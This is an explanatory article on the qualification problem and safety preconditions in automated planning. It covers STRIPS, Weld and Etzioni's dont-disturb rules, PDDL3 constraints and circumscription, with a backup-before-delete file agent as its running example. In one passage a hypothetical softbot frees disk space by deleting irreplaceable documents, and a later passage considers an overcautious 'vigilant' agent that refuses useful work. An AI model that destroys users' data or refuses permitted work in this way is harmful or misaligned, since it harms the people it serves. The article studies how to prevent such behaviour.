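# The qualification problem and safety preconditions in planning agents

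## Planning with preconditions, and why the list is never complete

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a program, called a planner, works out a course of action before an agent carries it out. The planner starts from a description of the current state of the world, a goal, and a model of the actions the agent can take. The model lists each action's preconditions, which must hold before the agent performs it, and its effects, which are the changes it makes. The planner then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to the goal.

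The qualification problem is that no finite list of preconditions names every circumstance that can stop an action from working or change what it does. McCarthy (1977) named the problem in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, where he considered what a program would have to know about boats before it could use one to cross a river.

The same problem arises when designers try to make a planning agent safe. Preconditions seem a natural place to put safety rules. If an agent may delete a file only when the file has a backup, its designers can make the backup a precondition of the delete action, and a planner that respects its preconditions will then never produce a plan that breaks the rule. The backup requirement is a safety precondition because it is there to prevent harm, and deletion would work without it. How much protection it gives depends on how planners handle preconditions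 in general.

### How a STRIPS planner works

STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, planned for a mobile robot that went from room to room and pushed boxes. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes the robot's world in logical formulas. When the robot is at location a and box B is at location b, the description contains ATR(a) and AT(B, b). Such a description is a state, the planner's representation of the facts that hold at one moment. A fact that can change from one state to the next, such as the position of a box, is a fluent.

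An action, which Fikes and Nilsson call an "operator", has a precondition and two lists. The add list holds the facts the action makes true, and the delete list holds the facts that may no longer be true afterwards. For example, pushing object k from m to n has the precondition ATR(m) and AT(k, m), since the robot has to stand where the object is. The delete list holds the same two facts, because the robot and the object both leave m. The add list holds ATR(n) and AT(k, n).

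An action is applicable in a state when its precondition follows from the facts in that state. STRIPS used a theorem prover to settle the matter; where all the conditions are plain facts, it is enough to look them up. Write Pre(a), Add(a) and Del(a) for the three parts of an action a. Then a is applicable in state S if Pre(a) ⊆ S, that is, if every precondition is among the facts of S, and the state that follows is

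S′ = (S − Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

Applying an action removes the facts in its delete list from the current state, then adds the facts in its add list. A plan is a sequence of actions in which the first is applicable in the initial state, each later one is applicable in the state its predecessor produces, and the last state contains the goal.

Fikes and Nilsson distinguished an operator from the routine it stands for: applying the operator changes the planner's description of the world, and running the routine makes the robot move. A precondition, as defined here, constrains the operator, whereas any harm comes from running the routine. The precondition tests the planner's facts about the disk or the room, and the result is the same whether or not those facts are correct.

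### Backing up a file, then deleting it

The file agent needs only two actions.

```
Backup(f)
  Precondition:  OnDisk(f)
  Delete list:   (empty)
  Add list:      BackedUp(f)

Delete(f)
  Precondition:  OnDisk(f), BackedUp(f)
  Delete list:   OnDisk(f)
  Add list:      Deleted(f)
```

The delete list removes facts from the model and is unrelated to the action Delete(f), which removes a file from a disk. Suppose the disk holds two files, Report and Notes, neither with a backup, and the goal is Deleted(Report).

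STRIPS worked backwards from its goal, and the same method does the job here. Deleted(Report) is not in the initial state, so the planner looks for an action that has it on the add list and finds Delete(Report). One precondition, OnDisk(Report), holds already. The other, BackedUp(Report), does not, and it becomes a new goal, a subgoal. The action that adds it is Backup(Report), which needs only OnDisk(Report). That holds, so the search is over, and the planner can apply the two actions in order:

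```
S0 = { OnDisk(Report), OnDisk(Notes) }

     apply Backup(Report)

S1 = { OnDisk(Report), OnDisk(Notes), BackedUp(Report) }

     apply Delete(Report)

S2 = { OnDisk(Notes), BackedUp(Report), Deleted(Report) }
```

S2 contains the goal, so the plan is Backup(Report), Delete(Report). The opposite order is not a plan, because Delete(Report) is not applicable in S0. If the designers had left BackedUp(f) out of the preconditions, the planner would have found a one-step plan, and executing it would have deleted the only copy of the report.

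The planner added the backup step without being told to because STRIPS treats an unmet precondition as something to bring about. This is a large part of the appeal of writing safety rules as preconditions, but it does not suit every condition. *Further Issues in Planning*, a set of lecture slides by Bundy, separates the preconditions a planner should try to achieve from "filter conditions", which must already be true. His reason was speed. On one puzzle, the separation cut a search of about an hour to a time too short to measure, and reduced memory use from about 2.7 billion cells to 10,100. The separation also matters for safety. Making a backup to satisfy BackedUp(Report) serves the purpose of the rule. But suppose the condition is that the owner has agreed to the deletion, and the agent has an action that sets the record of agreement. A planner that treats this condition as a subgoal would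 use that action even if the owner had not agreed, so the condition should be a filter condition.

### Leaks, hawks and potatoes

McCarthy's simplest rule about boats is roughly that if a boat is at one point on the shore, some things get into it, it travels to another point on the shore, and the things get out, then they are at the second point. He thought this too rigid to be true, since the crossing may fail if the boat is a rowboat with a leak or no oars. One can add that there must be oars and no leak, but a critic can then ask for a further qualification, such as that no passing hawk drops a cow turd squarely onto the exhaust stack of a diesel boat. The example is deliberately silly, and it represents all the events "that no-one has previously thought of". McCarthy wanted to be able to say that the boat will serve for the crossing "unless something prevents it", without specifying in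 advance what that something might be. A program that uses such a rule still has to prove, or at least conjecture, that nothing prevents the crossing.

Ginsberg and Smith's *Reasoning About Action II* also credits McCarthy with a second example, which has become the standard one. Turning the key starts a car only if there is fuel in the tank, the battery is connected, the wiring is intact, and there is no potato in the tail pipe. Drivers do not check the tail pipe, though a clogged one would keep the engine from starting.

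Thielscher, in *The Qualification Problem*, gives two independent reasons why making the list longer cannot work. One is that there may be any number of obstacles besides the potato. Ginsberg and Smith divide this into three problems. The planner's language may be unable to express an obstacle, there may be too many obstacles to write down, or, even if they are all written down, checking each one before each action may take too much computation. The file agent has all three problems. Its model has no fluent for whether the backup can be read. Its designers could add one, then others for whether the backup is on the same disk as the original and whether its only password is in the file the agent is about to delete. They could keep making sensible additions like these without ever completing the list.

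One reply is to state conditions more generally. Bundy suggests that a rule for moving a block should require only that nothing attaches the block to the table, with glue and nails listed elsewhere as ways of attaching it. Similarly, the agent could require that the file be recoverable. This is good practice and makes the preconditions of Delete(f) short again, but somebody now has to list what makes a file unrecoverable, and that list is also open-ended.

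The other reason is that a condition can hold when the agent checks it and fail by the time the agent acts, and even a complete list would not prevent this. Thielscher asks how a driver who has checked the tail pipe can be sure that it does not clog during the walk to the front door. Similarly, an agent may find that Report has a backup, but before it deletes the file, a colleague may clear out the backup folder or add a page to the report that the backup does not contain.

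Nothing like this can happen in a STRIPS model. In the classical framework, as the survey *Logic-based reasoning about actions and plans in AI* describes it, the world changes state only when an action occurs. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), the first report on the planner, adopted the convention that every relation an operator does not mention stays as it was, so the planner does not have to prove after each move of the robot that all the boxes are still in their places. The convention also means that BackedUp(Report), once in the state, stays there until one of the agent's own actions removes it, whatever colleagues do in the meantime.

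That convention addresses a related difficulty, the frame problem, which is how to say what an action leaves unchanged without listing it all. The ramification problem is how to account for an action's indirect effects, such as the shadow that moves when a block moves. The qualification problem comes before both, when one has to decide, in the words of Winslett (1988), "When is it reasonable to assume that an action will succeed?"

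### Possible and permitted

Preconditions can specify when an action is permitted as well as when it is possible. Delete(f) is possible only if OnDisk(f) holds, and permitted only if BackedUp(f) also holds. The operating system does not enforce the second condition and will delete a file whether or not it has a backup.

STRIPS lists the preconditions that make an action possible together with those that make it safe, without marking which is which. The planner treats them the same way, since the action is inapplicable if either kind is missing from the state. The logical literature on the qualification problem developed around possibility. In Thielscher's formulas, the predicate Poss(a, s) is true when action a is possible in situation s, and his obstacles also concern possibility, such as a block that is stuck to the table or a robot that has run out of energy.

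The difference shows when designers forget a condition. If they forget OnDisk(f), the planner may produce a plan to delete a file that somebody has already removed. When the routine runs, the system returns an error and the plan fails. The failure is minor and visible, and planning systems have long had ways to deal with it. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes a robot with a separate program, PLANEX, that supervised the execution of each plan, compared the results with the expected ones, and reran part of the plan when a step had failed.

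Suppose instead that the designers forget BackedUp(f). The routine deletes the file, Deleted(Report) enters the state, and a supervisor that compares results with expectations finds no discrepancy. The plan has succeeded by every measure in the model. Nobody notices the loss until somebody needs the report, perhaps months later, and rerunning the routine cannot bring it back.

So a missing condition of possibility usually makes a plan fail, while a missing condition of permission can cause harm. There are exceptions. A boat that springs a leak in the middle of the river both ruins the plan and endangers the passengers, so the absence of leaks is a condition of both kinds, and plenty of files could be deleted without a backup and nobody would miss them. Still, the difference affects how far everyday practice can reassure us. Thielscher calls it rational, on the face of it, to ignore the possibility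 of a potato in the tail pipe, because an agent that treated its absence as an ordinary precondition would have to check for it before every drive, along with all the other unlikely obstacles, and would never set off. The usual solution is to assume that nothing unusual is the case until there is some sign that it is. This works well for a car, since a driver who is wrong about the potato has a car that won't start and can look for the reason. The same assumption needs a separate justification when being wrong means losing a file for good, and there may be no sign of trouble until after the deletion.

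### Two problems under one name

Later authors have used "the qualification problem" for a narrower problem than the one McCarthy described, and it is much easier to solve. The narrow problem is to find all the preconditions implied by state constraints, which are general statements that every state must satisfy. In a world of toy blocks, for example, one constraint is that no two blocks occupy the same place. This implies that a block cannot move to an occupied place, so nobody has to write that down as a separate precondition.

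A state constraint does not always determine whether an action has an extra precondition or an indirect effect. Ginsberg and Smith illustrate this with the potato in the tail pipe. The constraint is that an engine cannot run with a blocked exhaust. When the driver turns the key, that constraint alone does not determine whether the engine fails to start or starts and blows the potato out. A potato in the nozzle of a space shuttle would surely not stop the launch. The file agent has a similar problem. Suppose the constraint is that any file a program has open is on the disk. If the agent tries to delete an open file, either the deletion fails or the program loses its file, and operating systems differ on which happens.

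Ginsberg and Smith therefore ask the designer to mark, for each action, the constraints that can block it. The program computes the result of the action ignoring those constraints, then checks whether the result violates any of them. If it does, the program treats the action as one the agent cannot perform. They found that this check adds almost no computation beyond computing the result, which the planner has to do anyway.

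Thielscher objects that conditions found in this way are ordinary preconditions, which must provably hold in any correct plan, whereas McCarthy meant conditions that an agent assumes by default because it could never finish proving them. The objection seems right, and the distinction matters for safety. A safety rule can be a state constraint, for instance that every deleted file has a backup. Deriving the precondition BackedUp(f) from that constraint is a narrow problem with a definite answer, but whether the backup will be useful to the person who needs it is a broad one.

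Suppose the designers of the file agent write down BackedUp(f), add every condition that their constraints imply, and have the agent check the whole list before it deletes anything. The list is finite, so a program can check all of it. If every safety precondition holds, is the action safe?

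## Turning a safety rule into a precondition

The answer depends on how the designers arrived at the list. The designers of the file agent gave Delete(f) the precondition BackedUp(f) because deletion was the danger they had in mind, and they may have overlooked another action that is just as dangerous. In Weld and Etzioni's *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), the designer states once which condition the agent must not destroy, and the planner works out what has to hold before each action. The title refers to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law, that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. One of the paper's examples closely resembles the file agent. A user tells a "softbot", or software robot, to bring disk use below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that it has not copied to tape.

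Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a utility function, which ranks states of the world from worse to better. A planner that uses one may have to examine every plan to find the best, whereas a planner that only has to respect constraints can stop at the first plan that does. They chose constraints for this reason, accepting that constraints are less expressive and, unlike a utility function, cannot allow a small loss for the sake of a large gain.

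### What the agent must not make false

A rule in their system has the form dont-disturb(C), where C is a logical sentence. For the softbot, C is the sentence that a thing is either on tape or still a file. With the fluents of the file agent, this becomes

C(f) = BackedUp(f) ∨ OnDisk(f)

that is, the file has a backup or is still on the disk. The variable f stands for any file. Putting a particular file in its place gives an instance of C, such as C(Report).

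Let S0 be the initial state and Sj the state after the j-th action of a plan A1, ..., An. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every instance C(x),

if S0 ⊨ C(x), then Sj ⊨ C(x)

where ⊨ means that the sentence on the right follows from the state on the left. In words, whatever instance of C holds at the start must still hold after each action. Some planners leave the order of certain actions open, and for them the condition must be met in every order that the plan allows.

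A dont-disturb rule is weaker than a requirement that C be true. Weld and Etzioni imagine a rule that nobody should be able to read Gore's files. If one of the files is already readable when the agent starts, the agent does not have to protect it, but it must not make any others readable. Likewise, the file agent does not have to do anything about a file that somebody deleted last year without a backup. Dont-disturb rules have the advantage that they never contradict one another, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. Rules that require conditions to be true may contradict one another, and no program can detect this for every possible set of rules.

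### Testing an action against the rule

Before the planner adds an action to a plan, it compares each of the action's effects with each rule, using a function called violation. The function takes an effect E and a sentence C and returns the condition under which E makes C false. If E is ¬P and C is P ∨ Q, the result is ¬Q, because C stays true without P as long as Q is true. The function returns True if E always makes C false, and False if it never does.

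Backup(Report) only adds BackedUp(Report), which cannot make C false, so the function returns False and the planner may use the action freely. Delete(Report) has the effect ¬OnDisk(Report), and the function returns ¬BackedUp(Report), because the deletion breaks the rule if the report has no backup.

The test takes little computation. The designer writes C as a series of clauses joined by "and", each made of simple statements joined by "or" (conjunctive normal form). If the action has e effects and the rule contains c simple statements, the test takes time O(ec), because in the worst case the planner compares every effect with every statement. Delete(f) has two effects and the backup rule has two statements, so the test needs at most four comparisons, while an action with six effects and a set of rules with a hundred statements would need at most six hundred. If the planner decides to delete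 something before it has decided which file to delete, the function may return a condition that is stricter than necessary. The resulting plans are still safe, but the planner may miss some safe plans. Weld and Etzioni believe that avoiding this would take exponential time in the worst case.

If the function returns anything other than False, the planner has four possible repairs:

1. Disavow. If the effect is already true in the initial state, the planner adds the action anyway, on the ground that it changes nothing.
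2. Confront. Some effects are conditional, which means that the action has them only if a further condition holds when the agent performs it. Emptying the trash, for instance, removes Report only if Report is in the trash. The planner adds the subgoal that this condition be false when the action runs.
3. Evade. The planner lets the effect happen and makes sure that the condition returned by violation is false afterwards. For Delete(Report), this means that the report must have a backup after the deletion.
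4. Refuse. The planner leaves the action out and looks for another way to reach its goal.

Weld and Etzioni apply this to the command `rm paper.tex`, which deletes a document. The planner cannot disavow the threat, because the document exists in the initial state, and cannot confront it, because the command deletes the document unconditionally. It can archive the document first, or refuse to delete it and look for disk space elsewhere.

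As worded, the first repair can still let the planner delete the only copy of a file. Suppose Report is on tape but not on the disk at the start, and the plan is to restore it from tape, erase the tape and then delete the file. Erasing the tape is acceptable because Report is on the disk by then. Deleting the file leaves Report off the disk, as it was in the initial state, so the planner disavows the threat and Report is lost. The repair has to compare each action's effect with the state just before that action, so that the planner rejects the deletion.

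All four repairs are quick. Disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the initial state, and refusing takes constant time. Their effect on the search as a whole is harder to predict. Each refusal removes a branch, which can speed the planner up, but it can also force the planner to search much deeper for a safe plan, or to search forever if there is none.

### Deriving the precondition

To evade a threat, the planner needs to know what must hold before the action so that a given condition holds after it. Working this out is called regression. For a simple action a and a fact p, there are three cases:

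```
Regress(p, a) = true    if a adds p
                false   if a deletes p
                p       if a does neither
```

To regress a sentence made of several facts, the planner regresses each fact and puts the results together. For the backup rule and the delete action this gives

```
Regress(BackedUp(f) ∨ OnDisk(f), Delete(f))
    = Regress(BackedUp(f), Delete(f)) ∨ Regress(OnDisk(f), Delete(f))
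    = BackedUp(f) ∨ false
    = BackedUp(f)
```

The rule protects only files for which C(f) holds before the action. Since Delete(f) already requires OnDisk(f), C(f) holds whenever the action is applicable. The safety precondition of Delete(f) is therefore exactly BackedUp(f), the condition the designers had written by hand.

The derivation becomes more useful when the agent has other actions. Suppose it can also clear a backup, wipe a file together with its backup, and empty the trash.

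| Action | Facts it removes | Condition that the rule requires beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Backup(f) | none | none |
| Delete(f) | OnDisk(f) | BackedUp(f) |
| ClearBackup(f) | BackedUp(f) | OnDisk(f) |
| Wipe(f) | OnDisk(f) and BackedUp(f) | none would suffice, so the planner refuses |
| EmptyTrash | OnDisk(f) for every f in the trash | every file in the trash has a backup |

A designer who thinks of the rule as a rule about deletion will probably miss ClearBackup(f). If only Delete(f) has the precondition, the agent can back up the report, delete it and then clear the backup without violating any precondition. Wipe(f) is a reason to regress the condition instead of checking it beforehand, because the report may well have a backup before the action but has none afterwards. For EmptyTrash, the planner can meet the condition by taking the report out of the trash (confrontation) or by backing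 it up (evasion).

Vermaelen and Holvoet (2023) do something similar for robots in *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming*, which extends a planner called Tumato. Tumato's users had to find every combination of state and action that could lead to an unsafe state and forbid each one separately. Vermaelen and Holvoet call this error-prone and inflexible, because the designer has to go through the combinations again whenever the system changes. In their version, the designer describes the unsafe states and the planner works out which actions to avoid.

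The repairs turn conditions into subgoals, so if a deletion requires the owner's agreement, a planner could still record that agreement itself. A second rule, dont-disturb(¬Agreed(f)), prevents this by letting the agent use an existing agreement but never create one.

### Cleaning up afterwards

Some conditions matter only when the agent has finished. An agent that searches old mail may have to uncompress the mail files, and nobody minds as long as it compresses them again. For such cases Weld and Etzioni define restore(C). A plan with the goal G satisfies it if, for every instance C(x),

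if S0 ⊨ C(x), then Sn ⊨ C(x) or G ⊨ ¬C(x)

Only the final state Sn counts, and the agent may leave C(x) false if the goal itself requires it to be false.

A dont-disturb rule overrides the user's order, but the order overrides a restore rule. If deleting valuable documents is the only way to free disk space, for example, the agent should refuse. People write dont-disturb rules for conditions so hazardous that the agent should never cause them. Restore rules express a general wish for tidiness, and somebody who gives an order that leaves one file uncompressed presumably still wants the order carried out. The formal definition is narrower, because it excuses breaking a restore rule only if the goal entails doing so. The goal "print this file" does not entail that the file stays uncompressed, even if there is no way to compress it again. The planning method follows the broader reasoning and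 lets the order override the rule in such cases.

In that method, the planner first finds a safe plan for the goal and ignores tidiness. It then goes through the actions, adds a cleanup goal for each restore rule that an action has broken, and tries to extend the plan to achieve these goals. If it cannot achieve one, it drops it and goes on to the next. Cleaning can itself make a mess, as when crumbs from the countertop fall on a clean floor, so the planner tests the new actions too.

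The method does not always find a tidy plan when one exists. If two actions would both achieve the goal and the planner chooses the one whose mess is permanent, the second phase cannot undo that choice. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they investigated, which they attribute to most actions in kitchens and on computers being reversible and cleanup goals rarely interfering with one another.

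Deleting the only copy of a file cannot be undone. Suppose the designers had written the backup rule with restore, and the tape is full. The planner would plan to delete the report, find that it cannot achieve the cleanup goal, drop that goal, and delete the report anyway. With dont-disturb, the planner would refuse to delete the report.

### What the test guarantees

The test checks one action at a time, but its result extends to whole plans. Call an instance of C protected if it holds in the initial state. Suppose the model predicts that no action in the plan makes a protected instance false, which the repairs ensure once disavowal is corrected. Then, if the initial state and the model of every action are correct, no protected instance becomes false while the agent carries out the plan.

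The proof uses induction on the number of actions performed to show that, after j actions, the planner's state Sj agrees with the real state of the world and every protected instance of C holds in it.

The claim is true before the first action, because the initial state is correct and an instance is protected only if it holds in that state. Suppose the claim is true after j − 1 actions. The planner's state agrees with the world, the model of the next action is correct, and only the action changes the world, so the predicted state Sj also agrees with the world. Every protected instance holds in Sj−1 by assumption, and the action passed the test, so every protected instance also holds in Sj. The claim is therefore true after j actions, and by induction after all of them.

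Because only instances that hold at the start are protected, the agent may create a scratch file and delete it without a backup. This is convenient, but the agent may also delete a new report it spent a day writing. A designer can protect files the agent creates by testing every instance that holds just before an action, and the same proof works. The agent then has to back up its scratch files before deleting them.

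Proving a rule by induction sometimes requires proving a stronger statement. Suppose the rule is that every deleted file has a backup, and ClearBackup(f) requires OnDisk(f). The rule alone allows a state in which a file is both deleted and on the disk, and clearing that file's backup would break the rule. If the designer adds that no file is both deleted and on the disk, the proof succeeds. *Reasoning About State Constraints in the Situation Calculus* describes a program that searches for such stronger statements. The program accepts only constraints that hold in every reachable state, though it may fail to recognise some that do.

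Weld and Etzioni take over the usual assumptions of classical planning and add one of their own, that each action description lists everything the action changes. The proof uses all of them, and each can fail:

- The agent's description of the initial state is complete and correct. A record of a backup may come from a job that failed.
- The agent is the only cause of change. A colleague may empty the backup folder.
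- Actions are indivisible. Deleting a large folder takes time and may stop halfway.
- The effects of actions are predictable. A backup that worked yesterday may fail today because the network is down.
- The model lists every effect. Report may contain the only password for the backups of other files.

If one of these assumptions fails, the planner's state may stop matching the world, and the test may then protect facts that are no longer true of the disk. Designers can relax the assumption about predictable effects fairly easily when they know which outcomes are possible. Vermaelen and Holvoet give each action an intended outcome and a list of alternatives, and their planner accepts an action only if all of these outcomes are safe. The induction then works for each listed outcome, but they offer no guarantee for events that nobody foresaw. Weld and Etzioni end with a list of open questions,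 and they say the most important is how to weaken the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

### Rules of conduct and laws of the domain

Ginsberg and Smith's check, which compares the result of an action with the state constraints marked as able to block it, also starts from a general statement and leaves the planner to find out which actions are in conflict with it. It is tempting to treat the backup rule as one more state constraint:

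Deleted(f) → BackedUp(f)

Suppose the planner knows that Report has no backup, and the designer has marked the backup constraint as one that can block Delete. The planner computes the state after Delete(Report), finds a deleted file without a backup, and treats the action as blocked. The derived precondition gives the same verdict in this case, but regression derives that precondition by working backwards from the rule to the state before the action. Ginsberg and Smith add that the forward computation identifies the fact responsible for the failure, so the agent could explain to its user that the report has no backup.

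The methods differ when the rule is already broken. If somebody deleted Notes without a backup last year, every later state violates the constraint, so the planner blocks every deletion, even of files that have backups. A dont-disturb rule avoids this because it applies to each instance separately.

A more serious difference is what the planner predicts if the agent performs a blocked action anyway. Under Ginsberg and Smith's definition, a blocked action leaves the state unchanged. This is plausible for a toy block that cannot move because another block is in the way, though they point out that the constraint gives no information about what an attempt would do. The moving block might stop, push the other one aside or damage it. The definition gives the wrong answer for the file, because the operating system does not check the backup rule and will delete the report.

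Suppose somebody asks the planner to check a cleanup script before running it. The script deletes Report, a file with no backup. The planner simulates the script, treats the deletion as blocked, and predicts that Report will still be on the disk afterward. It would make the same mistake with any script that deletes files without backups, because it treats the safety rule as a fact about what can happen in the world.

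If the designer does not mark the constraint as one that can block the action, the planner assumes that the action succeeds and changes whatever else is necessary to keep the constraint true. This is a sensible way to find indirect effects. In one of Ginsberg and Smith's examples, anything on the table hides a picture on the wall, and a planner that moves the television to the table correctly infers that the picture is no longer visible. But if the report has no backup, the same reasoning leads the planner to infer that Delete(Report) creates one, because under the constraint every deleted file has a backup. If a user asks the planner to make sure that the report has a backup, deleting the report is therefore a valid plan.

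These conclusions follow correctly from the constraint, but the mistake is writing the rule as a constraint. A planner can safely use a law of the domain as a premise, such as the fact that two blocks cannot occupy the same place, because it stays true whatever the agent tries to do. The requirement that every deleted file have a backup is a rule of conduct, which the agent can break. The two may have the same logical form, so the planner cannot distinguish them from the formula alone.

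Designers already have to say which laws block an action and which produce indirect effects, and *Reasoning About Actions* proposes a language for assigning different roles to constraints with the same logical form. A rule of conduct needs its own role, in which the planner uses it to decide whether an action is permitted but ignores it when predicting what the action does. Ginsberg and Smith's procedure needs only a small change to support this. The planner already computes the action's result without the marked constraint, and it should keep that result as its prediction even when it rejects the action.

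### Constraints on whole plans

A designer can also restrict the plan as a whole without changing the actions. TLPlan, a planner by Bacchus and Kabanza, does this with formulas of temporal logic, which describe how conditions may change over a sequence of states. It searches forward from the initial state and drops a partial plan as soon as it violates a formula.

The third version of PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), the standard language of the international planning competitions, includes constraints of this kind. *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2005) interprets them in the same basic way as TLPlan. Gerevini and Long let a designer put constraints in the file that describes the actions, because some constraints are safety conditions that "are not physical limitations" but that every valid plan must respect. This separates rules of conduct from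 the preconditions and effects that describe what actions do. A plan that breaks such a constraint is invalid, but the constraint does not change the prediction of what the plan would do.

Two of the constraints are natural candidates for the backup rule. A plan satisfies (always p) if p holds in every state from the initial one to the last. It satisfies (sometime-before p q) if, whenever p holds in a state, q held in some earlier state. The second looks like a direct translation of "back up before deleting", with Deleted(Report) for p and BackedUp(Report) for q, but it permits plans that lose the report:

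| Plan | BackedUp(f) required for Delete(f) only | dont-disturb(C) | always C | sometime-before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, Delete | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Backup, ClearBackup, Delete | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Backup, Delete, ClearBackup | accepts | rejects | rejects | accepts |

The last two plans leave no copy of the report anywhere. Sometime-before is satisfied if a backup existed earlier, even if it is gone when the agent deletes the file. The always constraint gives the right answers here, but it also applies to the initial state. If the designer writes it for all files and one file was lost before the agent started, no plan is valid.

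Constraints on whole plans can express requirements that a single precondition cannot, such as deadlines. PDDL3 does not allow temporal operators in preconditions, which refer only to the state in which the agent acts. A designer can often still express a requirement about the past by adding a fluent that records the past event. If the agent must notify the owner at some point before it deletes a file, the designer can add a fluent Notified(f), which the notification makes true and nothing makes false, and make it a precondition of Delete(f). This does not work for requirements about the future, because no fact in the current state records what the agent will do later.

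PDDL3 also has preferences, which a plan may violate at a cost that the designer sets. A preference in a precondition counts once for each time the agent performs the action without meeting it. If deleting a file without a backup costs 5, deleting three such files costs 15, and a planner that minimises total cost will delete them whenever the alternatives cost more. Weld and Etzioni's two rules, by contrast, have a fixed rank above or below the goal. A preference makes sense for files that are tedious to replace. For an irreplaceable file, the designer still has to choose a number, and the planner will delete the file if the alternatives cost enough.

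### Harm by doing nothing

Asimov's law also forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, which no precondition can express. A precondition restricts when the agent may perform an action, so an agent that never acts violates none. The empty plan also satisfies every dont-disturb rule. If the disk is failing and Report has no backup, the file agent can wait until the report is lost without breaking any of its rules.

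One way to require action is to make it a condition of a valid plan. In PDDL3, (sometime-after p q) means that whenever p holds, q holds in the same state or a later one. With OnDisk(Report) for p and BackedUp(Report) for q, the empty plan is invalid while the report has no backup. A related operator, always-within, adds a deadline. But these constraints apply only to the states that the planner predicts. If the disk begins to fail when the agent has no plan, the constraint has no effect until somebody runs the planner again.

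Tumato produces a policy instead, which assigns an action to every state the system could be in. Its designers can write reaction rules, which require or forbid a particular action in particular states. In Vermaelen and Holvoet's example, a factory robot that finds itself in the corridor with its conveyor belt running must stop the belt. The corresponding rule for the file agent would be

DiskFailing ∧ OnDisk(f) ∧ ¬BackedUp(f) ⇒ Exec(Backup(f))

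where Exec means that the agent performs the action. Safety conditions on states can also require action in Vermaelen and Holvoet's basic method, because the next state must be safe whether or not the present one is. If the condition is that every file on the disk has a backup, an agent that starts with one unprotected file has to back it up at once, and if two files are unprotected and it can back up only one at a time, no policy exists.

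Rules that require action, as in that last case, can conflict with one another or with rules that forbid actions. For example, the agent may have to back up a file but be forbidden to use the network that leads to the backup server. Rules that only forbid actions don't create this problem, because the agent can always comply by doing nothing. Tumato solves the planning problem before the agent starts work, so the designers at least learn of the conflict in advance.

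Weld and Etzioni call an agent vigilant if it prevents a human from harming herself. They consider requiring a user to confirm that she wants to delete all her files a primitive form of vigilance. They suggest adding an argument to each rule that names the agents it covers. With "self", the agent watches only its own actions. With "Sam", it also tries to prevent Sam from breaking the rule and cleans up after him, and with "everyone" it does so for all agents.

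They are doubtful about the idea themselves. The agent does not know what Sam is trying to do, so it may undo work he needs or tidy up while he is still busy. They also expect users would find vigilance extremely annoying. And since the agent never has complete information about a complex world, it might turn down useful work and spend all its time checking for dangers it could prevent.

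## Assuming that nothing unusual is the case

Ordinary logic gives an agent no way to assume that nothing unusual is the case and then drop the assumption when it learns otherwise. This logic is monotonic, meaning that a conclusion that follows from a set of facts still follows when more facts are added, because the old proof remains valid. The file agent needs to conclude from an ordinary description of the disk that the backup of Report is readable, and to drop that conclusion if it learns that the backup drive has failed. Reasoning in which new facts can overturn old conclusions is called nonmonotonic, and a conclusion that an agent holds only until it meets evidence to the contrary is called a default assumption.

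In *Circumscription*, McCarthy uses an old puzzle to argue for assuming that nothing unusual is the case. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines a listener who suggests walking to a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out. When the speaker excludes bridges, the listener proposes a helicopter and then a winged horse, and on hearing the solution he objects that a sea monster may swallow the boat. However many possibilities the speaker excludes, the listener can raise another. McCarthy wanted a rule that lets a reasoner conclude that there is no bridge and no monster because neither the puzzle nor common knowledge about boats requires one.

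### Writing "unless something is wrong" into a precondition

Thielscher works out the idea for a robot called Robbie that moves toy blocks on a table. In an ideal world, the precondition of moving a block is

```
Poss(Move(r, u, v, w), s)  ↔  Clear(u, s) ∧ On(u, v, s) ∧ Clear(w, s)
                              ∧ u ≠ w ∧ v ≠ w
```

Robot r can move block u from v to w in situation s if and only if u is on v, nothing is on top of u or w, and w is a different place from v. A situation is the moment reached by a particular sequence of actions. S0 is the initial situation, and Do(a, s) is the situation after doing action a in s.

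Suppose Robbie tries to move block B9 onto block B34. All the conditions hold, but the attempt fails because B9 is stuck to the table. What Robbie has observed now contradicts its own axiom, and since anything at all follows from a contradiction, its knowledge is useless for planning. Thielscher therefore adds two conditions to the right-hand side:

```
∧ ¬Ab(Movable(u), s) ∧ ¬Ab(Functioning(Gripper-of(r)), s)
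```

Ab is an abnormality predicate. Ab(Movable(u), s) means that something unusual prevents anyone from moving u in situation s, and the other formula means that the robot's gripper is not working normally. Together, the two formulas cover glue, nails, a flat battery and obstacles nobody has thought of, because the axiom does not list the ways a block can be immovable. These are all strong qualifications because they make the move impossible. Robbie's failure with B9 no longer causes a contradiction, because an abnormality can explain it.

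On its own, the new axiom makes planning harder. Robbie must prove that the block and the gripper are normal before it can conclude that a move is possible, and it has no facts from which to prove this.

### Circumscription

McCarthy's solution was to assume that a predicate applies only to the things to which it must apply, given the known facts. He called this circumscribing the predicate. If A(P) is a sentence that states the facts about a predicate P, circumscribing P allows the reasoner to use every formula of the form

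```
( A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x)) )  →  ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))
```

where Φ is any condition one cares to put in place of P. In words, if Φ meets every requirement that the facts place on P, and Φ applies only to things that have P, then it applies to everything that has P. So P cannot apply to more things than it needs to. If the facts are that A, B and C are blocks, one can choose "x is A, B or C" for Φ, and it follows that there are no other blocks. If somebody adds that D is a block, this no longer follows.

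Circumscription has an equivalent description in terms of models. A model is a complete description of how things might be that makes all the facts true. A model is minimal if no other model with the same objects makes P true of only some of the things that have P in the first model. McCarthy proved that whatever circumscription yields is true in every minimal model. There may be several minimal models. If the only fact is that A is a block or B is a block, then A is the only block in one minimal model and B is the only block in another. The reasoner can conclude that one of them is the only block, but not which.

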